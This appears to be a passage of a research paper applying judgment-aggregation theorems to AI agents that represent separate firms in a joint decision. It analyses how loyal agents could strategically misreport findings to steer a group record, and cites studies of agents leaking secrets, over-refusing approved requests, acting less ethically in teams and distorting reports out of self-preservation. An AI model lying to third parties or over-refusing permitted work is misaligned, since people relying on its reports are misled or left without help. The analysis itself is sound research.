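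Even a dictatorship fails to prevent misreporting. If agent 2 alone decided, it would still report that the supplier was insecure, because its firm wants that result and a truthful report wouldn't produce it. By contrast, Dietrich and List's impossibility theorem for closeness-respecting preferences still allows a dictatorship in which the dictator reports truthfully.

Two weaker versions of the assumption help only a little. The first is that agents care only about the decision on *c*. By the same proof, the group's judgment on *c* must then be fixed in advance, though its findings on *a* and *b* may still depend on the reports. The firms could therefore remove the motive to lie about the supplier only by making the decision independent of the agents' answers. The second is that the group knows what each principal wants. Even if everyone knows that agent 2's firm opposes the contract whatever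 the facts are, the rule can't let agent 2's report affect *c*. Whenever a sincere report would lead to signing and another report wouldn't, agent 2 would submit the other one. The group can use its knowledge of the conflict of interest only to exclude agent 2's report from the decision.

The result covers only aggregation rules without payments, penalties or checks on the evidence. It also assumes that a loyal agent will submit any report that helps its principal, which is a strong interpretation of loyalty.

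### What loyalty asks of the agent

The law of agency defines loyalty more narrowly. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) describes the duty of loyalty in the Restatement (Third) of Agency, the standard summary of American agency law. An agent must act for the principal's benefit in everything connected with their relationship. In practice, the agent may not profit on the side, support the other party to a transaction, compete with the principal, or use the principal's property or confidences for anyone else. These rules prohibit betraying the principal. They don't require agent 2 to say that a secure supplier is insecure, and Kolt notes that an agent is also legally expected to obey *lawful* instructions and be honest with third parties.

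An agent can be disloyal while telling the truth. Riedl and Desai (2025), in *AI Agents and the Law*, describe a shopping agent that finds an item at two prices, $425 and $450, and buys the more expensive one because the company that runs the agent has a deal with that seller. If agent 2's developer had a similar deal with the supplier, agent 2 might vote to sign for that reason. It would then have betrayed its firm even though its report on security and delivery was accurate. Riedl and Desai say computer science has paid too little attention to loyalty and to the third parties an agent deals with. *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* (2026) places the duty of loyalty on the developer, who must not put its own commercial interests ahead of the user's, and lists candour as a separate duty from loyalty, care and good faith.

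A fiduciary in this sense has to ask what is good for the principal, which may differ from what the principal says it wants. Political theorists distinguish a *delegate*, who votes as the constituents would, from a *trustee*, who votes for what the trustee thinks is best for them. *From Delegates to Trustees* (Fulay, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) tested both roles on four language models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet. Each model voted on policies on behalf of a hundred invented American voters. As a delegate, the model predicted the voter's choice. As a trustee, it estimated how well each option would serve the voter over time and picked the better one.

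When the models voted as trustees, with weight on the long term, support for cutting carbon emissions rose from 75% of the voters to nearly 100%, in line with expert opinion. On contested questions, the votes moved towards the model's default, which is how it voted when it had no voter to represent. GPT-4o's agreement with its default rose from 63% to 83%, and average support for more immigration across the models rose from 59% to 92%. These results come from older models and imaginary voters, but the same mechanism could affect the three firms. If their agents run on the same model and act as trustees, they may vote alike because they share a default view of what is good for a company. That would reduce conflict between the agents without making any of them better informed about its own firm.

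A delegate can express what its firm wants by voting on the conclusion *c*, but not by voting on the premise *a*. Delegates therefore suit conclusion-based voting, provided that everyone understands the votes as expressing wishes. Premise-based voting needs agents that report what they think.

Some firms will think of their agent as a courtroom advocate, who makes the best case for one side. Advocates can be partisan because someone else gives the verdict. Agent 2 both argues and votes, and permission to pick the most favourable evidence when arguing doesn't extend to returning a false finding. The firms could separate the two jobs by letting their agents argue before a fourth agent that decides, but they would then have reason to fight over the choice of that agent.

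### How researchers measure loyalty

Tests of agent loyalty have mostly covered bargaining, where the main danger is that an agent reveals too much. In *Loyal Agents*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe a loyal agent as one that keeps private information from an opponent who could exploit it and bases its decisions on evidence its principal has authorised. They hold that this loyalty must stay within the limits of truthfulness, law and safety. In their tests, GPT-5.5 revealed a tenant's budget during a rental negotiation. Training against a simulated opponent cut such leaks by 31 to 44 percentage points in small models.

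The requirement to use authorised evidence would be awkward in a group that is supposed to reason together. Huang and colleagues score whether a decision rests on authorised evidence, not whether the other side's claims are true. If agent 3 produced a genuine shipping record, an agent 2 that was loyal in this sense might disregard it unless firm 2 had approved it as a source.

*Faithful Delegates?* (Liu, 2026) tests 17 open-weight models on duties taken from agency law, using 1,764 scenarios such as refund disputes and deposit claims. The counterparty follows a fixed script, so the loss from an indiscretion can be measured exactly. When a simple rule-based negotiator adds one sentence that reveals its principal's limit, its share of the available gain falls from 0.70 to zero. The language models breached at least one duty in 48% of the agreements they reached. One duty is candour, which Liu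 defines as making no false factual claims on the principal's behalf. But the headline score excludes candour, and the published figures don't include false claims to the counterparty.

PrincipalBench, which Li and Shi (2026) introduced that June in *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?*, has a similar gap. It consists of 75 conversations in which an agent represents a principal against another party, played by a second language model, that probes, flatters and invents deadlines. The benchmark sorts failures into six kinds:

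- *leakage*, revealing a fact that the principal wanted kept private
- *capitulation*, giving up the principal's position under pressure
- *posture*, hinting that the principal is eager or in a hurry
- *authoring*, writing a document that contains the leak or the concession
- *moderation*, exposing a third person's confidences
- *sanity*, refusing a harmless request that the principal has approved.

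Li and Shi ran 13 models on 36 of the items. Nine models failed in at most 19.5% of trials. Three others, including GPT-5, failed in 54% to 75%, almost always because they refused to do things they should have done. A prompt with seven rules of loyalty helped some of the nine and made the three worse. None of the prompting or training methods Li and Shi tried produced a model that both kept secrets and cooperated when it should.

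None of the six kinds covers false statements to the other party. The judges, which are language models, do flag fabrication and deception, but Li and Shi count these flags only in the total because they were too rare to measure reliably how well the judges agreed. The last of the seven rules does tell the agent not to fabricate facts or commitments. Li works for Pine AI, which sells agents that handle customers' billing disputes over the phone, so the company has a commercial interest in agents that hold firm against the other side. That interest may have influenced which failures got their own category, but it doesn't discredit the measurements.

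One item resembles the problem of the collective record. The chair of a conference committee asks the agent to draft a public summary of why the committee rejected a paper. Two reviewers suspected plagiarism and a third withdrew because of a personal connection, but the chair wants the summary to mention only weaknesses in method. The agent passes if it follows the chair's instructions. Even if every sentence in the summary is true, the summary misleads the rejected author about the committee's reasons.

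A bargaining agent can usually protect its principal by saying nothing, for example by declining to name the lowest price it would accept. An agent that has to vote yes or no on the supplier's security doesn't have that option, so good scores for discretion are weak evidence of how it would vote.

Li and Shi also point to a case in which loyalty and honesty conflicted in a commercial model. According to Anthropic's documentation, the training of Claude Opus 4.7 included practice in business skills and in resisting hostile agents, which accidentally contributed to dishonest behaviour. Anthropic dropped that training for Opus 4.8. The new model was more honest, but it was easier to scam and negotiated worse deals.

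## Which rules leave no opening, and what they give up

The three firms can jointly choose a voting rule, which determines what a misreport can achieve, even though none of them can control what the other two want. Dietrich and List (2007) describe exactly which rules no agent can manipulate.

### Independence and monotonicity

A rule is *independent* if the group's judgment on each proposition depends only on the agents' judgments on that same proposition. It is *monotonic* if the group still accepts a proposition it already accepted when one more agent comes to accept it. Dietrich and List prove that a rule with universal domain is non-manipulable exactly when it is independent and monotonic.

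Independence and monotonicity are enough to leave no opening for misreporting. If an agent accepts *p* but the group doesn't, independence means that only the agent's vote on *p* can affect the group's judgment on *p*. The agent already votes yes, so its only alternative is to vote no, and by monotonicity losing a vote can't get *p* accepted. The same reasoning applies in reverse to an agent that rejects a proposition the group accepts.

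Conversely, if a rule isn't monotonic, there is a profile at which the group accepts *p* but would stop accepting it if one more agent accepted it. If that agent sincerely accepts *p*, it can get *p* accepted by pretending to reject it.

If a rule isn't independent, there are two profiles in which each agent's view of *p* is the same, yet the group accepts *p* in only one of them. Replacing one agent's judgment set at a time turns one profile into the other. Universal domain guarantees that the rule returns a result at every step, and at some step the group's judgment on *p* must change. The agent whose judgment set is replaced at that step has the same view of *p* before and after, so the group agrees with that view under one of the agent's two judgment sets and disagrees under the other. If the agent's true set is the one that leads to disagreement, it can submit the other set and make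 the group's judgment on *p* match its own.

Premise-based voting has exactly this flaw on the question of whether to sign.

| | Agent 1 accepts | Agent 2 accepts | Agent 3 accepts | Agents that accept *c* | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original profile | *a* and *b* | only *a* | only *b* | Agent 1 | Sign |
| Changed profile | *a* and *b* | only *a* | neither | Agent 1 | Don't sign |

The group's judgment on *c* differs between the two rows, even though each agent's judgment on *c* stays the same. The lower row is what the group sees when agent 3 falsely rejects *b*. Monotonicity still holds, because an agent that switches to accepting *c* must accept both premises, so neither premise loses a vote.

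Dokow and Falik note that the theorem still holds when the group's judgments may be inconsistent. Propositionwise majority voting is therefore non-manipulable, even though it produces contradictory judgments in the supplier case.

Independence is hard to defend as a principle of good reasoning, because it requires a group's judgment on a derived question to ignore what its members think about the questions it derives from. In their 2026 paper, Dietrich and List justify it on the ground that a rule that takes those judgments into account gives someone an opportunity to manipulate it.

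### The impossibility theorem

The 2007 paper goes on to ask which rules meet four conditions together:

- *universal domain*: the rule returns a result for every possible profile
- *collective rationality*: that result is always complete and consistent
- *responsiveness*: for every proposition that could be true or false, the group accepts it at some profile and doesn't accept it at another
- *non-manipulability*: no agent can manipulate the result on any proposition at any profile.

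If the agenda is path-connected, Dietrich and List prove, only a dictatorship meets all four.

An agenda is *path-connected* if a chain of conditional entailments leads from every proposition on it that could be true or false to every other. A proposition *p* *conditionally entails* *q* if *p* and some other propositions on the agenda together entail *q*, where those other propositions are consistent with *p* and also with ¬*q*.

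The supplier agenda is path-connected, because every proposition leads to *c* and *c* leads to every proposition. In the table, *r* stands for the connection rule. In this logic, rejecting *r* means holding that exactly one of *c* and (*a* ∧ *b*) is true. The steps for *b* are the same as those for *a*.

| From | With the help of | To |
|---|---|---|
| *a* | *b*, *r* | *c* |
| ¬*a* | ¬*r* | *c* |
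| *r* | *a*, *b* | *c* |
| ¬*r* | ¬*a* | *c* |
| ¬*c* | ¬*r* | *a*, and from there *c* |
| *c* | *r* | *a* |
| *c* | *b*, ¬*r* | ¬*a* |
| *c* | *a*, *b* | *r*, and from there (with ¬*a*) ¬*c* |
| *c* | ¬*a* | ¬*r* |

An argument with three agents shows how a dictator arises. Call a set of agents *decisive* for a proposition if the group accepts it whenever they all accept it and the others reject it. Suppose agents 1 and 2 are decisive for *a*. Let all three agents accept *b* and *r*, while only agents 1 and 2 accept *a* and *c*. A responsive, independent and monotonic rule accepts whatever all the agents accept, so the group accepts *b* and *r*. It also accepts *a*, so it must accept *c* to be consistent. Agents 1 and 2 are therefore also decisive for *c*. Since the agenda is path-connected, repeating this step makes them decisive for every proposition.

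Now suppose that no single agent is decisive. When agent 1 alone accepts a proposition, the group must accept its negation. Agents 2 and 3 accept that negation, so they are decisive together. The same is true of every other pair. But in the original supplier case, agents 1 and 2 accept *a*, agents 1 and 3 accept *b*, and all three accept *r*. The group must then accept *a*, *b* and *r*, and therefore *c*, which only agent 1 accepts. This makes agent 1 decisive, which contradicts the assumption. So one agent must be decisive alone for every proposition. Eckert and Herzberg (2009), in *It all depends on independence*, use a general form of this argument for groups of any size.

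The best-known result of this kind is the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, from the 1970s. If voters rank the candidates and at least three can win, every non-dictatorial rule sometimes lets a voter gain by misreporting their ranking. Dokow and Falik point out that a voter's ranking shows which of two winners they prefer, but an agent's judgment set doesn't show which of two collective judgment sets it prefers. Judgment aggregation also produces the same kind of object that the agents submit, whereas an election turns rankings into a single winner. This difference matters for loyal agents because one that decides alone may have a reason to lie, while a dictator in an election has none, since it reports what it wants.

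### When the firms fix the connection rule in advance

The three firms agreed on the connection rule before the meeting. If their agents are not allowed to dispute it, the agenda shrinks to *a*, *b*, *c* and their negations, and it is no longer path-connected. Rejecting one proposition can lead to rejecting another, as when ¬*a* entails ¬*c*, but it never leads to accepting another. The 2007 theorem therefore no longer rules out every rule other than dictatorship.

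In *Judgment Aggregation by Quota Rules*, Dietrich and List (2007) study rules under which the group accepts each proposition *p* if at least *m*ₚ of the *n* agents accept it. Such a rule always produces consistent group judgments exactly when, for every minimal inconsistent set of *k* propositions, the thresholds add up to more than *n*(*k* − 1). A set is minimal inconsistent if its members can't all be true, but dropping any one of them makes the rest consistent. Besides the pairs of a proposition and its negation, the supplier agenda has three such sets: {*a*, *b*, ¬*c*}, {*c*, ¬*a*} and {*c*, ¬*b*}.

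For the group to reach exactly one of *p* and ¬*p* every time, the two thresholds must add up to *n* + 1. Putting this into the conditions for the three sets gives

- *m*_c ≥ *m*_a and *m*_c ≥ *m*_b
- *m*_a + *m*_b − *m*_c ≥ *n*.

The only solution is *m*_a = *m*_b = *m*_c = *n*. The group accepts each proposition only if every agent does, and otherwise accepts its negation. This unanimity rule treats all agents alike, gives reasons for every decision and leaves no opening for manipulation. It is consistent because all the agents accept *c* exactly when all of them accept both *a* and *b*.

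The drawback is that every agent has a veto on every question. In the supplier case, agent 3 alone rejects the security and agent 2 alone rejects the delivery dates, so the group records that the supplier is insecure and late. Two of the three agents disagree with each finding, even though no agent lied. If either of two findings were enough for the conclusion, as in the criminal appeal, the opposite rule would work, and the group would answer yes to a question whenever any agent did.

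This solution depends on treating yes and no differently, which Dietrich and List (2026) rule out with a condition called *pairwise neutrality*. Suppose the group splits into two camps, each united behind one judgment set, and one camp wins. If the camps swap judgment sets, the same camp must still win. The unanimity rule fails this test because a single agent that rejects everything beats two that accept everything, but loses to them after the swap.

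### Numbers and probabilities

The same 2026 paper extends the theory to questions with many possible answers. The three agents that estimated a delivery delay at 10, 12 and 20 days could use the median, 12, instead of the average, 14. The agent that estimated 20 would still think the result was too low, but it couldn't raise the median by reporting a higher number.

| What this agent reports | Average | Median |
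|---|---|---|
| 20 days (sincere) | 14 | 12 |
| 38 days | 20 | 12 |
| 5 days | 9 | 10 |

If the agent with the highest estimate exaggerates, the average rises but the median stays at 12. If it reports a number below 12, the median falls, moving further from its estimate. Similarly, the agent that believes 10 can only move the median up, away from its own estimate. The agent that believes 12 has no reason to misreport, because the median already matches its estimate.

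Dietrich and List prove that a non-manipulable rule must again treat each issue independently. It must also satisfy *reinforcement monotonicity*, meaning that if an agent switches its report to the group's figure, the figure doesn't change. Averaging fails this condition because if the agent reporting 20 switches to the group's average of 14, the average falls to 12.

The median, however, can break a constraint between variables, as it did with the GDP estimates. If the agents also estimate the cost of each day of delay, and each agent's total cost is days multiplied by cost per day, the median total may not equal the median number of days multiplied by the median cost per day.

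| | Days late | Cost per day | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | 10 | €6,000 | €60,000 |
| Agent 2 | 12 | €3,000 | €36,000 |
| Agent 3 | 20 | €2,000 | €40,000 |
| Median | 12 | €3,000 | €40,000 |

Twelve days at €3,000 cost €36,000, not €40,000. Agent 2 is in the middle on both factors but has the lowest total, because each of the other agents combines a low figure with a high one. Each column has its own median, and the order of the agents changes from column to column.

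The group can fix this by taking medians for the two factors and multiplying them, which is the numerical version of premise-based voting. The total is then €36,000. But agent 1 thinks the total is €60,000, and it can get that result by reporting 20 days instead of 10. This raises the median delay to 20 days, and 20 times €3,000 is €60,000. Agent 1 has moved the group towards its view of the total but away from its view of the delay, just as agent 3 did when it voted against *b*.

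Dietrich and List call a set of questions *non-simple* if three or more answers can be inconsistent together but become consistent when any one of them is dropped. The supplier case and the cost estimates are both non-simple. For such questions, no non-manipulable rule accepts every profile, always gives consistent results, treats all agents alike and satisfies pairwise neutrality. This result covers more agendas than the 2007 theorem, including the supplier agenda with a fixed connection rule, but it requires more of the rule than not being a dictatorship.

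Asking agents for probabilities and averaging them removes the discursive dilemma but still leaves room for strategic misreporting. If the yes and no votes in the supplier case become probabilities of 1 and 0, the averages are 2/3 for *a*, 2/3 for *b* and 1/3 for *c*, which are consistent with one another. But an agent that believes punctual delivery has a 30% chance can report 0% to pull the average down.

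Dietrich and List (2023), in *The impossibility of non-manipulable probability aggregation*, prove that this weakness is general. They assume that the group starts from more than one proposition and assigns probabilities to everything it can build from them with "and", "or" and "not". A non-manipulable rule must then be independent. By a theorem from the early 1980s, an independent rule that adopts any probabilities on which all agents agree must be a weighted average. A weighted average shifts whenever an agent with some but not all of the weight changes its report to match the group's figure, so the only non-manipulable rule that preserves unanimous agreement is a dictatorship.

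*Fairness and Strategy-Proofness in Automated Market Makers* (2026) reaches a similar result for logarithmic pooling, which multiplies the agents' probabilities instead of adding them. Either one agent dictates the group's probabilities, or some agent can gain by misreporting. The paper measures an agent's gain by how close the group's whole set of probabilities comes to the agent's own.

### Giving up reasons, or taking them in order

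Since the conditions can't all hold, the firms have to give one up. Conclusion-based voting avoids manipulation by giving up completeness, which leaves the firms without collective reasons for their conclusion.

The firms might try to add reasons after the vote. In their paper on quota rules, Dietrich and List also study *sequential* rules, under which a group takes propositions in a fixed order and votes only on those that its earlier judgments leave open. If the three agents vote on *c* first, it fails two to one. Security then passes two to one. The group can no longer accept *b* without contradicting itself, so it records without a vote that delivery will be late. If it had voted on delivery before security, it would instead have recorded that the supplier was insecure.

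Dietrich and List show that sequential rules are strategy-proof essentially only when the order makes no difference. The order matters here, and a different kind of agent can now gain by misreporting. Agent 3 trusts the delivery dates. If it falsely votes to sign, *c* passes, and both premises follow from *c*, so the group accepts *b*. An outcome-oriented agent would never do this, but a reason-oriented agent that cared mostly about the delivery finding would. Starting with the decision instead of the premises therefore shifts the exposure to manipulation from the decision to the reasons.

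### Raising the threshold

Another option is to accept a proposition or its negation only with a large majority. *When to defer to supermajority testimony* (List 2006) proves that the threshold must be above *n* − *n*/*z*, where *z* is the size of the largest minimal inconsistent set on the agenda.

A group of *n* consistent agents cannot accept all *z* propositions in an inconsistent set if each proposition needs more than *n* − *n*/*z* supporters. Each agent must reject at least one of the propositions, so there are at least *n* rejections in total. Suppose the group accepts them all under a threshold of *m* supporters. Then each proposition has at most *n* − *m* rejections, and the set has at most *z*(*n* − *m*). So *n* ≤ *z*(*n* − *m*), which means that *m* is at most *n* − *n*/*z*.

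For the supplier, *z* is 3 if the connection rule is fixed, because the set {*a*, *b*, ¬*c*} has three members. If the agents also vote on the rule, it joins that set and *z* is 4.

| | *z* = 3 | *z* = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 agents | above 2, so 3 votes | above 2.25, so 3 votes |
| 11 agents | above 7.33, so 8 votes | above 8.25, so 9 votes |

With eleven agents and a fixed rule, a threshold of seven votes is too low to guarantee consistent judgments. If four agents accept both premises, four accept only *a* and three accept only *b*, then *a* has eight votes and *b* and ¬*c* have seven each, so the group accepts all three even though they are jointly inconsistent.

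Requiring eight votes prevents the contradiction but may leave the group with no view on the contract. If five agents accept both premises, three accept only *a* and three accept only *b*, each premise passes with eight votes. Signing gets five votes for and six against, so the group has no view on it, despite accepting both premises and the rule that links them to the contract. List notes that only unanimity generally avoids such gaps. Eckert and Herzberg show that, on agendas with enough connections, if a non-manipulable group may leave questions open but must accept whatever follows from its judgments, an *oligarchy* governs it, meaning a fixed set of agents whose unanimous judgments become the group's. If all agents count equally, the oligarchy includes everyone, so the group again needs unanimity.

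Thresholds also rise with the number of criteria. If a contract had to pass ten tests instead of two, *z* would be 11, and eleven agents would need to be unanimous. List suggests that a group might tolerate contradictions that involve many propositions and exclude only the more blatant ones. Nine votes out of eleven would be enough to rule out any contradiction among four or fewer propositions, however many tests there were. Tolerating the larger contradictions may be acceptable for a person's beliefs, but an auditor would question a record of a contract that passed ten tests and was still refused.

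### Restricting the profiles

The theorems assume that any combination of views can occur, but in practice some may not. Dietrich and List show that the median is consistent if the agents' estimates are *comonotonic*, meaning that, of any two agents, one gives figures at least as high as the other's on every variable. This would hold if, for example, agents who expected a longer delay also expected a higher daily cost. The same agent would then give the median figure on every variable, and the group would adopt that agent's consistent estimates.

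For yes-or-no questions, a looser condition called *unidimensional alignment* is enough. It requires that the agents can be lined up from left to right in a single order so that, for every proposition, all who accept it are on one side and all who reject it are on the other. In the supplier case with a fixed rule, 58 of the 64 profiles meet this condition. The other six are the discursive dilemmas, so in the 58 the firms could use propositionwise majority voting without contradicting themselves.

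Excluding particular opinions isn't enough. Eckert and Herzberg prove that non-manipulability still requires independence as long as agents can hold the remaining judgment sets in any combination. If the firms decided, for example, that no competent agent could reject both premises, 27 profiles would remain, including all six dilemmas.

A restriction on what agents believe also doesn't restrict what they report. Suppose agent 1 accepts both premises, agent 2 accepts only *a* and agent 3 rejects both. The profile is aligned, and majorities accept *a* and reject *b* and *c*. If agent 3 falsely accepts *b*, the reports form a dilemma. The firms could refuse to process these reports, but that would suit a principal that wants delay.

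### Dictatorship, lotteries and weaker guarantees

Letting one agent decide meets every condition of the 2007 theorem but ignores the other two agents. The firms could make this fairer by drawing lots for whose judgment set to adopt. The theorem doesn't cover lotteries, because it applies only to rules that give one definite result for each profile. An agent that wants its own judgments to prevail would still have no reason to lie, but in the supplier case the firms would have a one-in-three chance of signing, whatever the merits of the contract.

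Dokow and Falik suggest requiring only that a rule be immune to full manipulation, in which an agent misreports to gain agreement with the outcome on some issues without losing it on any others. They show that every agenda has such a rule that also treats all agents alike. One example is the rule that picks the consistent judgment set with the fewest total disagreements with the agents' judgments.

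With the connection rule fixed, the supplier case produces a three-way tie under that aggregation rule. Adopting any one agent's judgment set creates four disagreements, and rejecting everything creates five. Suppose the firms break ties in favour of signing. If agent 3 reports that it rejects both premises, the set that accepts only *a* has three disagreements and every other set has at least four, so the contract fails. Agent 3 gives up agreement on delivery to get agreement on the contract. The guarantee still holds, but it does not protect against an agent that cares only about the contract.

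### When wishes no longer follow judgments

All these solutions assume that agents want the group to share their judgments, but loyal agents may not want this. If they don't, no rule that responds to reports on the decision is strategy-proof, though how much damage one agent can do still varies between rules. The table extends the earlier count of profiles to more rules, again with a fixed connection rule and assuming that the other agents report sincerely.

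| Rule | Profiles at which sincere agents sign | An agent can reverse the decision in favour of its own judgment | An agent can reverse the decision for its principal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Premise-based | 16 of 64 | 6 | 48 |
| Conclusion-based | 10 of 64 | 0 | 36 |
| Majority, aligned profiles only | 10 of 58 | 0 | 30 |
| Unanimity | 1 of 64 | 0 | 10 |
| Dictatorship of one agent | 16 of 64 | 0 | 64 |

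Dictatorship satisfies the 2007 theorem, but it is the rule most exposed to misreporting when the dictator serves a principal with an interest in the result.

The median is also no longer immune to misreporting. If the agent that sincerely estimates a delay of 12 days works for a firm that wants a longer estimate, it can report 20 and raise the median from 12 to 20. Reporting an even higher number would keep raising an average, but it can't raise the median any further, because the median of three reports always lies within the range set by the other two.

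Unanimity does best in the table largely because it almost never leads to a contract. At the one profile where it does, any of the three agents can stop the signing with a false vote. The rule protects a firm well from being bound to a supplier its own agent distrusts, but not from a partner that wants to block a good supplier.

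## What the group loses in honesty, coherence and accuracy

Counting the decisions that an agent can reverse by misreporting leaves out the findings that enter the collective record with them. The honesty, coherence and accuracy of that record all matter, and a record can have any one of these properties without the others.

- It is *honest* if its findings are the ones that the group's voting rule would return from the agents' sincere judgments.
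- It is *coherent* if its findings are consistent with one another and include reasons that support the decision.
- It is *accurate* if its findings are true.

If two agents misread an audit report and sincerely report that an insecure supplier is secure, the record is honest but inaccurate. If agent 2 believes the supplier is secure but reports that it is insecure, and the supplier does happen to be insecure, the record is dishonest even though it is accurate.

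The definition of honesty mentions the voting rule because the meaning of a finding depends on that rule. Under the unanimity rule, "insecure" means only that at least one agent had doubts, so the finding can be honest even when two of the three agents trust the supplier.

### A coherent record that no agent believes

In the original supplier case, agent 1 accepts both premises, agent 2 accepts only *a*, and agent 3 accepts only *b*. The record depends on the procedure and on who misreports.

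| Procedure and reports | Record | Honest? | Coherent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Propositionwise majority, all sincere | *a*, *b*, ¬*c* | Yes | No, it contradicts the connection rule |
| Premise-based, all sincere | *a*, *b*, *c* | Yes | Yes |
| Premise-based, agent 3 misreports | *a*, ¬*b*, ¬*c* | No | Yes |
| Premise-based, agents 2 and 3 misreport | ¬*a*, ¬*b*, ¬*c* | No | Yes |
| Conclusion-based, all sincere | ¬*c* | Yes | Consistent, but without reasons |

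When agents 2 and 3 both misreport, the group adopts a set of judgments that no agent holds. Yet an auditor would see nothing wrong with the record, because the reasons fit the decision. If only agent 3 misreports, the record matches what agent 2 believes, but it still contains a finding about delivery that two agents think is false.

Under propositionwise majority voting, by contrast, agents that want the group to adopt their own judgments have no reason to misreport, but the resulting record can contradict itself. The firms must still decide whether to sign. If they follow the findings on the premises, they are in effect using premise-based voting, and agent 3 again has a reason to deny that the supplier is punctual. If they follow the vote on *c*, the votes on the premises don't affect the decision, so agents that care only about the contract have no reason to lie about the supplier. But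 the firms then have honest findings that support signing and a decision not to sign.

### From loyal agents to a false record

Dietrich and List do not apply their theory to agents that serve separate principals. Combining the theory with loyalty gives the following argument:

1. Each agent reports whatever serves its principal.
2. The principals' interests differ, and they concern the conclusion.
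3. The group needs complete and consistent judgments on the premises and the conclusion.
4. Any voting rule that provides such judgments, and lets the agents' reports affect the decision, leaves openings for misreporting.
5. The agents use these openings.
6. The collective record can therefore be false even though every agent is loyal.

Research on groups of AI agents often traces the conflict of interest to the agents themselves. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar, 2026) describes a supervising agent that hands out subtasks and combines the results, for example by voting. The other agents know things that the supervisor doesn't, which is harmless while their incentives match the supervisor's, but an agent that has acquired a goal such as self-preservation may distort its reports. Rauba and colleagues call the gap between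 what the supervisor intended and what it gets *agency loss*. In the supplier case, however, agent 3 needs no goals of its own to misreport, and firm 3 gets exactly the result it wanted. The loss falls on the group, which is not the principal of any agent.

The second step, that interests differ and concern the conclusion, is plausible for many joint decisions. *The Coming Crisis of Multi-Agent Misalignment* (Carichon, Khandelwal et al., 2025) describes a hypothetical case in which agents for a humanitarian organisation, two governments and a logistics company arrange medical aid after an earthquake. All four principals want the aid to arrive, but they want different allocations. The humanitarian organisation wants it to go where the need is greatest, each government wants its own citizens served first, and the company wants to keep costs down. The allocation would depend on facts such as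 which roads are open and which hospitals are full, so an agent could serve its principal by misstating those facts.

Other principals may care about the findings themselves. Dietrich and List note that supporters of deliberative democracy often expect people to be reason-oriented when they deliberate, while economists tend to assume they are outcome-oriented. They say it is an empirical question which assumption is right in each setting. If every firm wanted only a correct assessment of the supplier, premise-based voting would be safe and the argument would fail.

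However, agents may misreport even when they all want the same *decision*. *Premise-based versus outcome-based information aggregation* (de Clippel and Eliaz, 2015) studies voters who all want the decision that fits the facts but have imperfect information about them. These voters may misreport for two reasons. They may think that wrongly signing is worse than wrongly refusing, or the reverse. Also, a vote matters only when the others are evenly split, so each voter should consider what such a split would imply about the facts. That implication may conflict with the voter's own information.

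De Clippel and Eliaz prove that premise-based voting can always do at least as well for such voters as a direct vote. Their proof starts from any equilibrium of the direct vote. Everyone who would have voted yes submits the same set of premise reports, which implies yes, and everyone who would have voted no submits another set, which implies no. The decision is the same, and no voter can do better by deviating. In the supplier case, these reports would be yes on both premises or no on both, which is also what outcome-oriented agents submit. So a group with a common interest can also produce a false record. When interests differ, the misreports no longer have to serve a goal the group shares.

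Whether a group needs complete judgments depends on its purpose. Firms that can manage without collective reasons can vote on the contract alone and keep false findings about the supplier out of the record. But they lose what Rabinowicz and Bovens (2004), in *Democracy and Argument*, call contestability, which means that people affected by a decision can challenge it by questioning the reasons behind it. A supplier that knows only that it lost a vote can't do this because it has no reasons to question.

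The claim that every such rule leaves openings is the most secure part of the argument, although one of the theorems behind it is less general than it looks. Dietrich and List point out that their impossibility theorem treats the "if and only if" in the connection rule as true whenever *c* and (*a* ∧ *b*) are both true or both false. If one reads the connection rule as also covering what would hold if the facts were different, the theorem no longer applies to agendas like the supplier's, and better rules for combining judgments become possible. Those rules help only if agents want the group to share their judgments. When a principal may want either decision whatever its agent believes, an opening exists wherever a report can change the decision, however one reads the connection rule.

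Not every agent has to use its opening for the record to become false, since agent 3's misreport is enough by itself.

### Whether an agent that lies is aligned

A critic could object that an agent that lies to its principal's partners isn't well aligned. *Alignment* usually means that an AI system acts according to human intentions or values. Großmann (2026) notes in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* that recent definitions from the AI developer OpenAI and from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, count deceptive behaviour as misalignment whether or not it causes harm. By that standard, agent 3 is misaligned even if firm 3 is happy with it.

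The objection is correct about the word, and it limits the argument to loyal agents. An agent that puts honesty towards third parties above its principal's wishes is not loyal in this sense, and if every agent were like that, none would use the opportunities to misreport. In *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, LaCroix (2026) argues that one should ask whether a system is "aligned enough, for whom, and at what cost". A system can pursue one group's goals perfectly and be misaligned for everyone else. Agent 3 is aligned for firm 3 but misaligned for firms 1 and 2. Making it honest would shift the harm to firm 3, which would have to sign a contract it doesn't want.

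Each firm also chooses only its own agent, so Firms 1 and 2 can insist on strict honesty from their agents and still end up with a false finding about delivery.

Several researchers have argued more broadly that well-behaved agents don't guarantee a well-behaved group. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (2026) argues that an agent can match its specification perfectly and still take part in harmful collective dynamics. Großmann says that alignment "does not compose", so a group needs its own assessment even after each member has passed one.

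The best evidence comes from teams with a shared goal. Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, gave twelve tasks to single models and to teams of agents running on the same model. The tasks set business goals against ethics. In one, the goal was to raise a regional bank's profits, which a real bank had done through discriminatory lending. The teams achieved more of the business goals but followed the developer's ethical guidelines less closely. On the consulting tasks, Claude Opus 4.1 scored 2.92 points higher for ethics when working alone than in a team, on a scale from 1 to 7. Single models refused more often, but the gap was still 2.27 points when refusals were excluded.

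Shen and colleagues attribute part of the gap to the division of labour, because agents that worked on a narrow part of a task overlooked the ethical limits on the whole task. When one agent refused to take part, the others stopped emailing it and carried on. The three firms' agents can't exclude one another this way because each has a vote, but the others can still outvote an honest agent.

Other mechanisms produce similar failures. *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026) reports that conformity can trap populations of individually aligned agents in a misaligned state, and that a few hostile agents can push a population into such a state, where it remains after they stop. In *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), simulated agents competed for limited computing power, and each harmed the shared system by requesting what would most improve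 its own work. Telling them to put the system's rules first made the system more efficient but didn't remove the problem. A firm that adds "be honest with the other agents" to instructions that otherwise reward winning might see a similar partial improvement.

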